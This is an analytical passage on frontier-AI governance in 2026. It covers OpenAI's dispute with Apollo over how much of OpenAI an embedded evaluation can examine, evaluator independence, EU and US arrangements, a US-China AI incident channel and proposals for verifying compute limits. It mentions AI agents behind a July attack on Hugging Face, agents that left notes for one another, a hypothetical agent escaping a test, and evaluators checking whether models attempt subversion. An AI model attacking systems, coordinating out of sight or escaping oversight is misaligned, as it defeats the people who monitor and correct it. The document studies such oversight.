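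The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the full scope of the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said that evaluators would have access to OpenAI's largest training run of this kind, transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Neither side named a specific request OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

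Apollo agreed to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring their reasoning would reveal it. The scope matters because records of one training run can support the claim about training only for that run, and cannot show how OpenAI's employees and agents used other models inside the company. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

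Meinke and Chen may both be describing Apollo's access accurately. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in two stages, and Chen was talking about the first. If the agreement had set the date of the second stage and specified which records Apollo would then receive, outsiders could tell whether OpenAI was late. Without those terms, if Apollo says that OpenAI has narrowed the assessment, OpenAI can reply that the assessment has only begun.

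### Did vague terms allow the gap?

The September pledge was vague, which made it easier for OpenAI to offer less. It gave no date, so OpenAI can still say it intends to keep the pledge. It also did not define the access, so each evaluator had to negotiate separately with a company that could choose another evaluator.

But Anthropic's pledge was almost as vague as OpenAI's, and Anthropic came much closer to fulfilling it. The difference must lie partly in what the two companies wanted, or in how much each could safely give. OpenAI could also have used precise wording. The Forum's conditions came out almost two months before OpenAI's agreements, and METR had proposed detailed terms in October, including private interviews with staff. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, so it knew it was choosing less complete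 terms.

Even the vague promise made criticism easier. Reporters, researchers and one of the evaluators all compared the agreements with the phrase "employee-like access" and said they fell short. They could not have done this if Altman had promised only to "work with outside experts". More exact terms would have let them say that OpenAI had broken its promise on a particular date. That would have given OpenAI more reason to keep its promise, but perhaps not enough to change the outcome.

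Because Anthropic had committed unconditionally, it could not withdraw METR's access in response to OpenAI's narrower terms without breaking its own pledge. Offering access only if OpenAI did the same would have given Anthropic some leverage, but METR might then still have had no access to either company in December. Going first at least got six evaluators into Anthropic within five weeks.

It is harder to say whether Amodei's promise also got evaluators into OpenAI. Altman made his own promise hours later, but OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and the White House Accord, and it had already let in METR and Redwood in July. It might have signed similar agreements even if Amodei had published nothing.

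### Checking a pacing promise from the inside

Embedded evaluators can best check a pacing promise when it concerns specific events. If a company says it will not begin a training run before January, an evaluator with access to the computing logs can see when it began. If the company says nobody will use a new model for capability research during its first 14 days, the evaluator can check usage logs to see who used the model and for what. The evaluator would still have to read some of the projects to decide whether the company had labelled capability work as safety work.

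Evaluators may confirm that one run followed the rules, but establishing that no other run broke them is much harder, because evaluators may not know about every run. If a developer has broken its promise in one of five equally important runs, evaluators who choose a run at random have a one in five chance of picking that one. In the testing game, a developer gained 1 by cheating, so the penalty would have to exceed 5 to deter it. If the developer chooses the run, it can always show evaluators a clean one, and no penalty would be large enough. OpenAI itself chose the run for its first assessments, although its largest run is a reasonable place to look for misbehaviour. To check a pacing promise, evaluators would need a list of all runs and a way to confirm that it was complete, perhaps by comparing it with the use of the company's computers.

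Evaluators also cannot observe what a company would have done without its promise. They could confirm that Anthropic did not begin pretraining in November, but whether it would otherwise have begun then is a matter of judgement. Plans from before the announcement would help them judge, as would the new model's architecture, which Anthropic normally withholds. A more efficient design can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing, so a company could keep to a limit on computing and still speed up.

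Publication rules are a further problem, because a pacing promise is largely about models that a company has not released, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. Anthropic also regards details of its training and computing power as commercial secrets. An evaluator could avoid much of this difficulty by publishing a short verdict without figures, stating that the company had complied by a certain date, had not complied, or had not provided enough information to decide. The company's rivals would learn what they needed to know about the promise without learning much about the model.

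Competitors would also need to learn quickly that a company had started racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can break down when a firm can race for too long before its rival finds out. METR and Redwood finished their work at OpenAI on 11 August and published their summary more than ten weeks later. Apollo's assessment is due to last four months, and American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Reports on that timetable can help regulators and the public judge a company, but they would reach competitors too late to protect them.

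A team of six can also review only a limited amount of material. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objected that large banks have teams of resident examiners backed by decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time at Anthropic just keeping up with documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Checking two or three dated promises would take far less work than assessing all of Anthropic's risks, but METR would have to set time aside for it.

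### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator that depends on a company for money has a reason to assess it leniently. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Apollo generally asks the companies it assesses to pay a market rate, because it thinks evaluation should become a properly paid profession. It accepts no payment that depends on the outcome and no other grants or investments from those companies, and it takes staff with a financial interest off the work, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

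These rules address the crudest kind of pressure, but a company that pays a fixed fee can still hire a different evaluator next time. Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but assessing a possible buyer is still awkward.

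Evaluators' dependence on access may matter more than money. They can't work without access, and both companies choose their own evaluators. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 and METR still has to agree the terms of its second assessment at OpenAI, so both have reason to stay on good terms with the company. Meinke's complaint shows that evaluators sometimes speak up anyway, but Chen's reply suggests that doing so can strain the relationship. Other evaluators will have noticed both the complaint and the reply.

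OpenAI's employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers dismissed by the company, wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside organisations as they used to. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. All three are in a dispute with OpenAI, but if they are right, evaluators could be allowed to interview staff and still hear very little.

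A common fund could reduce both kinds of dependence. If every developer paid into it and an outside body assigned the evaluators, no company could punish a critical report by choosing a friendlier evaluator. In its letter, the Forum asks for funding that continues even when findings are unflattering, but does not say who should provide it.

### Towards a common standard

By December 2026 the industry had several competing texts. The Forum had a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Transluce will use it to report the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had seven principles, Anthropic had three levels of access, and METR and Apollo had their own proposals. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings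 had little influence on development decisions.

An industry standards body could make one of these texts a condition of membership. The terms would have to specify which evaluators qualify, which records they can see, how long a company has to request redactions, and who decides if the company refuses access. A developer could then offer to accept the terms once certain other developers had accepted them, and its rivals could check that offer. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have made such an offer in September because neither had defined what it had promised.

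One minimum for all developers might work better than separate bargains like the four that OpenAI signed, as it did in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, unless the least willing developer set it. In that case, the minimum might resemble the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, at which evaluators examine a narrow question and need the company's permission to publish. Developers that already do more would have to remain free to do so and to say publicly that the minimum is too low.

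In November, Amodei proposed a legal requirement for embedded evaluators at frontier developers. Congress would still have to define the evaluators' access, and the companies that negotiated these agreements would lobby over the definition.

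## What governments offered, joined and refused

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law, but the European Union's AI Act already imposes some duties of this kind on developers. It requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from hackers and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

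### The EU code of practice

On 10 July 2025 the EU published a code of practice on how companies can meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, explained that the code is voluntary but the law behind it is binding. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, says that a company that signs should be presumed to comply. A company that does not sign must prove compliance another way, and the European Commission announced that it would check such companies more strictly.

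OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused on 18 July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules.

The code has no participation threshold, and a signatory's duties do not depend on whether its rivals sign. It needs no such condition because the AI Act makes Cedar bear most of the cost of testing whether or not it signs. Refusing to sign therefore saves Cedar little and gives Ash and Birch no reason to leave. In the testing game, by contrast, Cedar could avoid that cost by staying out, while Ash and Birch paid for their own tests.

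For the same reason, Meta's refusal revealed little about its willingness to test its models. xAI's partial signature was a little more informative. It signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it objected more to the copyright rules than to the safety rules. It may also have expected the safety chapter to add little burden.

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, more than a year after Meta refused. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

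Later that month the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, gives 24 August. One set covered safety, security and independent testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined, and the Commission can then test the model itself.

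Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has faced closer scrutiny than the companies that signed, because the Commission has not named the recipients. It seems to have chosen the 30 companies for what they had failed to do, not for refusing the code. Signing probably did not spare a company from questions about safety, since the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that the office had contacted developers of some of the most advanced models, and most of those developers had signed. The Commission also opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over Grok, xAI's chatbot, but this was not a penalty for xAI's partial signature, because it concerned sexual images and fell under a different law.

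Meta's refusal to accept the European code did not obviously damage its reputation with other governments. Fourteen months later, its chief executive signed an agreement at the White House alongside the heads of companies that had accepted the code.

### American testing agreements

The United States has relied on agreements that companies can decline without penalty. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by May 2026 five companies had testing agreements. Each signed separately, and no published term made one company's participation depend on another's. The government could not use the agreements to stop a release, so a company risked little by joining before the others.

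In August 2026 the government proposed a more demanding arrangement, a voluntary review of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it at the White House. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials wanted models that were nearly ready to launch, so the review could delay a release by as much as a month. During that time the developer's staff would apparently have only limited access to the model.

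The administration did not publish the terms. According to Nolan's sources, the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either phrase. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used for that decision may be secret.

This secrecy makes it hard to blame anybody for refusing. If xAI released a model without a review, outsiders could not tell whether the company had refused one or the model was exempt. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, also criticised the secrecy and called the process "de facto licensing". Companies may find secret terms useful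 because they can cooperate with the government without telling investors how long a model might be delayed.

The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. A closed developer could therefore wait 30 days while a rival released an open-weight model immediately. The AI Act avoids this problem for the most capable models, because it does not exempt them when the developer releases them openly.

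### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

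The companies promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both.

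The AI Accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, does not make any company's commitments depend on what its rivals do. It says every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and that the companies will carry out the controls whether or not the law requires them. If Meta skipped its audit, Google would still be committed to its own. None of the commitments limits the pace of development.

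The agreement sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement names no common auditor or test method. Each company could therefore hire an auditor that asks easy questions and still comply.

Several other executives attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD. Little can fairly be inferred from this, because nobody has published a list of the people the White House asked to sign, and some of the executives' companies do not train frontier models. Microsoft does train its own models, so its reasons would be worth knowing, but it drew little criticism for not signing.

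The promises became easier to check on 3 December, when officials met the six companies again. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, took part in its place, and Nvidia still took part although Huang had resigned in November.) CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the dates they agreed:

| By | Each company should |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place |
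| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance |

From January, a reporter can ask each company who its auditor is, and any company without one will have missed a deadline it accepted. The September pledges on embedded evaluators had no deadline. But the White House announced no penalty for missing the auditor deadline, and a company can meet it with a weak auditor.

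Of the European and American arrangements, only the code has a law behind it, and none is known to use conditional participation.

| Arrangement | If a company refuses or fails | Does its duty depend on rivals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code, 2025 | It must still obey the law, and can face fines if it does not | No |
| US testing agreements, from 2024 | No published penalty | No published condition |
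| US review before release, August 2026 | It is voluntary | Unknown, because the terms are secret |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No legal penalty | No |

This is partly because a government can ask each company directly, without needing the companies to reassure one another, and partly because these arrangements involve testing and oversight, which a company can accept even if its rivals do less. A limit on pacing would be harder for a company to accept without its rivals, and no government had proposed one to the companies by early December.

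### American and Chinese responses to the calls for a slowdown

No government can compel another in the same way. The final step in Amodei's September essay was worldwide cooperation, which only governments could undertake. Trump dismissed the worries behind it as the work of "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms of the White House meeting as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

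At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, he has warned that far-reaching international rules could hold America back in its race with China.

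China's leaders spoke much more warmly about safety, but their reported statements did not endorse a slowdown, and nothing they proposed would require one. In the summer Xi Jinping said AI should stay "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency plans. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks from AI, according to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper.

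In Shenzhen, Trump rejected international regulation in "any form". That includes a limit that bound China equally, which would answer his objection if he were worried only about the race with China. Xi could test the objection by publishing a specific limit that China would accept if the United States did. Trump would then have to say whether he feared losing the race or disliked the limit itself, just as Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium led the Reagan administration to say that it wanted to keep testing.

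China may have its own reasons not to make such an offer, partly because an equal slowdown would preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The United States has also been trying to slow China without slowing itself. It tightened restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology days before the November meeting, and China threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. Relaxing those restrictions is an obvious concession for Washington to offer in return for a limit, but some American officials would see it as giving away the lead.

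By early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government appeared to have published terms on which it would accept a limit on AI development. The bluffing calculation makes this slightly surprising, because each could have proposed a limit at little risk while the other was so unlikely to accept. But the calculation assumes that making the offer earns credit. Trump has told his supporters that limits would stifle an American success, so he might lose credit by proposing one. Xi already earns some credit abroad by calling for safety in general terms, and exact terms might add little to that while giving Washington an offer it could accept.

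The United States and China have agreed on a narrow limit before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either side to give up anything it was known to want, and neither could verify that the other was complying.

### The incident channel and the dialogue

The US and China made progress on reporting. On 16 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Five days later, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described a plan for an alert system covering incidents that threaten national security.

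After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry's account matched the American one on the channel and the November date, which is some evidence that both sides understood the deal the same way.

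But the announcement left out most of what complete terms contain. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would call for its use, or what information each side would share. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

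The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot warn of an incident it does not know about. The companies may be slow to notice. OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour behind the July attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Triolo suggested an AI agent breaking into systems in either country as the threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher one of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not lead to a warning.

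A government may not believe even a prompt warning. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and disables a Chinese hospital. Washington would want Beijing to believe that it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had attacked on purpose, so Beijing could not tell from the message alone which was true. Records of the agent's instructions could make the claim more believable, but they could also reveal how its developer builds and tests models. DiGiovanni and Clifton's strong country faced the same problem, because inspectors who could confirm its strength would also find its weak point. The two governments could agree in advance on the few records each would hand over after an accident and how the recipient may use them.

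Both countries gain from avoiding a war over an accident, so they need little trust to set up such a channel. For the same reason, agreeing to it reveals little about whether they would accept limits. McGuire thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most the two countries' relations allow.

On 10 or 11 November Bessent said the United States had established the dialogue and he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, quotes the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its summary, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither leader announced a breakthrough, and the United States had not yet published its own summary when The Straits Times reported the meeting in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen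 even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to the same article. No published account seems to show that officials held the separate round of talks due in November.

Other governments want more. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks for AI. But a country without a leading developer cannot offer to slow one down. It can offer access to its market, as the EU does, or help develop testing methods.

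### Joint testing by government institutes

Several governments have already tested AI models together. In November 2024 the EU and a group of countries including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore launched an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not a member. The network's first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had already released for anyone to download. The institutes ran similar tests of its knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. When they compared results, they found that small differences in method could change the outcome. In 2025 some members tested AI agents in several languages for problems such as leaked private information and fraud.

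A government could join these exercises without revealing a secret model or delaying a release, so its participation is weak evidence of whether it would accept a limit on development. The exercises were useful because a limit that depends on test results cannot work if two countries test the same model and get different results. The American and Soviet scientists who measured each other's explosions in 1988 had to solve a similar problem before their governments could rely on the results. American and Chinese institutes could begin in the same way, by testing a model that both can already download.

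### Why limits are hard to check across borders

A promise to slow AI development is much harder to check than a promise to stop testing nuclear bombs. An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, whereas a training run happens inside a building full of computers that may also be serving customers. Satellites can find a large data centre and measure some of the heat it gives off, but they cannot show which program is running. Training is even harder to identify when it uses reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for ordinary users.

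Indirect evidence would produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 large data centres hides a forbidden run, and that monitoring electricity use detects 90% of forbidden runs but also flags 10% of innocent centres. Only about one in twelve alarms would be correct. Inspectors would have to go inside the centres to find out which ones, and a government that also uses the computers for military work would have a strong reason to keep them out.

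A limit on computing power also weakens with time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for two years after an agreement, a developer could reach the old level with an eighth of the computing. A training run that needed 10,000 chips would then need only 1,250, and would be easier to hide. The estimate is uncertain. If the halving time were 14 months, the developer would still need about 30% of the original computing, but if it were five months, the developer would need less than 4%. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly and negotiate each reduction.

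Openly released models are a further difficulty, because no government can recall the copies. A country could keep its promise not to train a large model, but download somebody else's and improve it with much less computing than training one from scratch would take. The government of the country where the developer is based might also say that a private company's release did not break the government's promise. Nolan described the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. Any limit that left them out would therefore miss much of what the United States wants to control, but a ban on releasing them would take away one of the main ways Chinese developers compete.

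Evidence can also come too late. Suppose two countries agree to develop at half their usual speed, and one secretly carries on at full speed. After six months, it has made three months' more progress than the other, which some observers think is the gap between the leading Chinese and American developers. If inspectors need four months to detect the cheating and the governments argue about the evidence for another two, the other country will respond only after the cheat has gained those three months. It can then return to full speed, but it will start from behind because the cheat keeps what it has learned.

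### Proposals for verification

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that would check the training itself. It works in three stages:

1. Each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, but it cannot match a different one.
2. The developer keeps a record of its training runs. Inspectors take a sample of chips and check that their fingerprints match the record, repeating short stretches of the training if necessary.
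3. Governments keep track of who owns the chips, so that nobody can assemble a large number outside the system.

Under such a system, an inspector could confirm that a declared run obeyed the rules without taking the model away. The third stage is the weakest because companies have already sold large numbers of chips without the recording feature, smugglers move others across borders, and China makes some of its own. Inspectors who see only declared chips cannot rule out a run on undeclared ones, just as evaluators who see one training run at OpenAI cannot vouch for the others.

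One response is to combine methods, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. If each of three independent methods missed a forbidden run half the time, all three would miss it one time in eight. Methods that depend on people would help most against undeclared data centres, because somebody has to build and run the centres, but they may work worse in a country where reporting a state secret can lead to prison.

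Much of the equipment still has to be built and tested. Neither country would trust a monitoring device that the other had made alone, because it could also spy on the chips or switch them off. Both sides would have to inspect the device's design and then try to cheat it. American and Chinese engineers could do this on a small group of chips that holds nothing secret. One team would hide forbidden runs among ordinary work, and the other would look for them. Neither government would have to accept any limits to take part, and both would learn how large a run they could expect to catch and how quickly.
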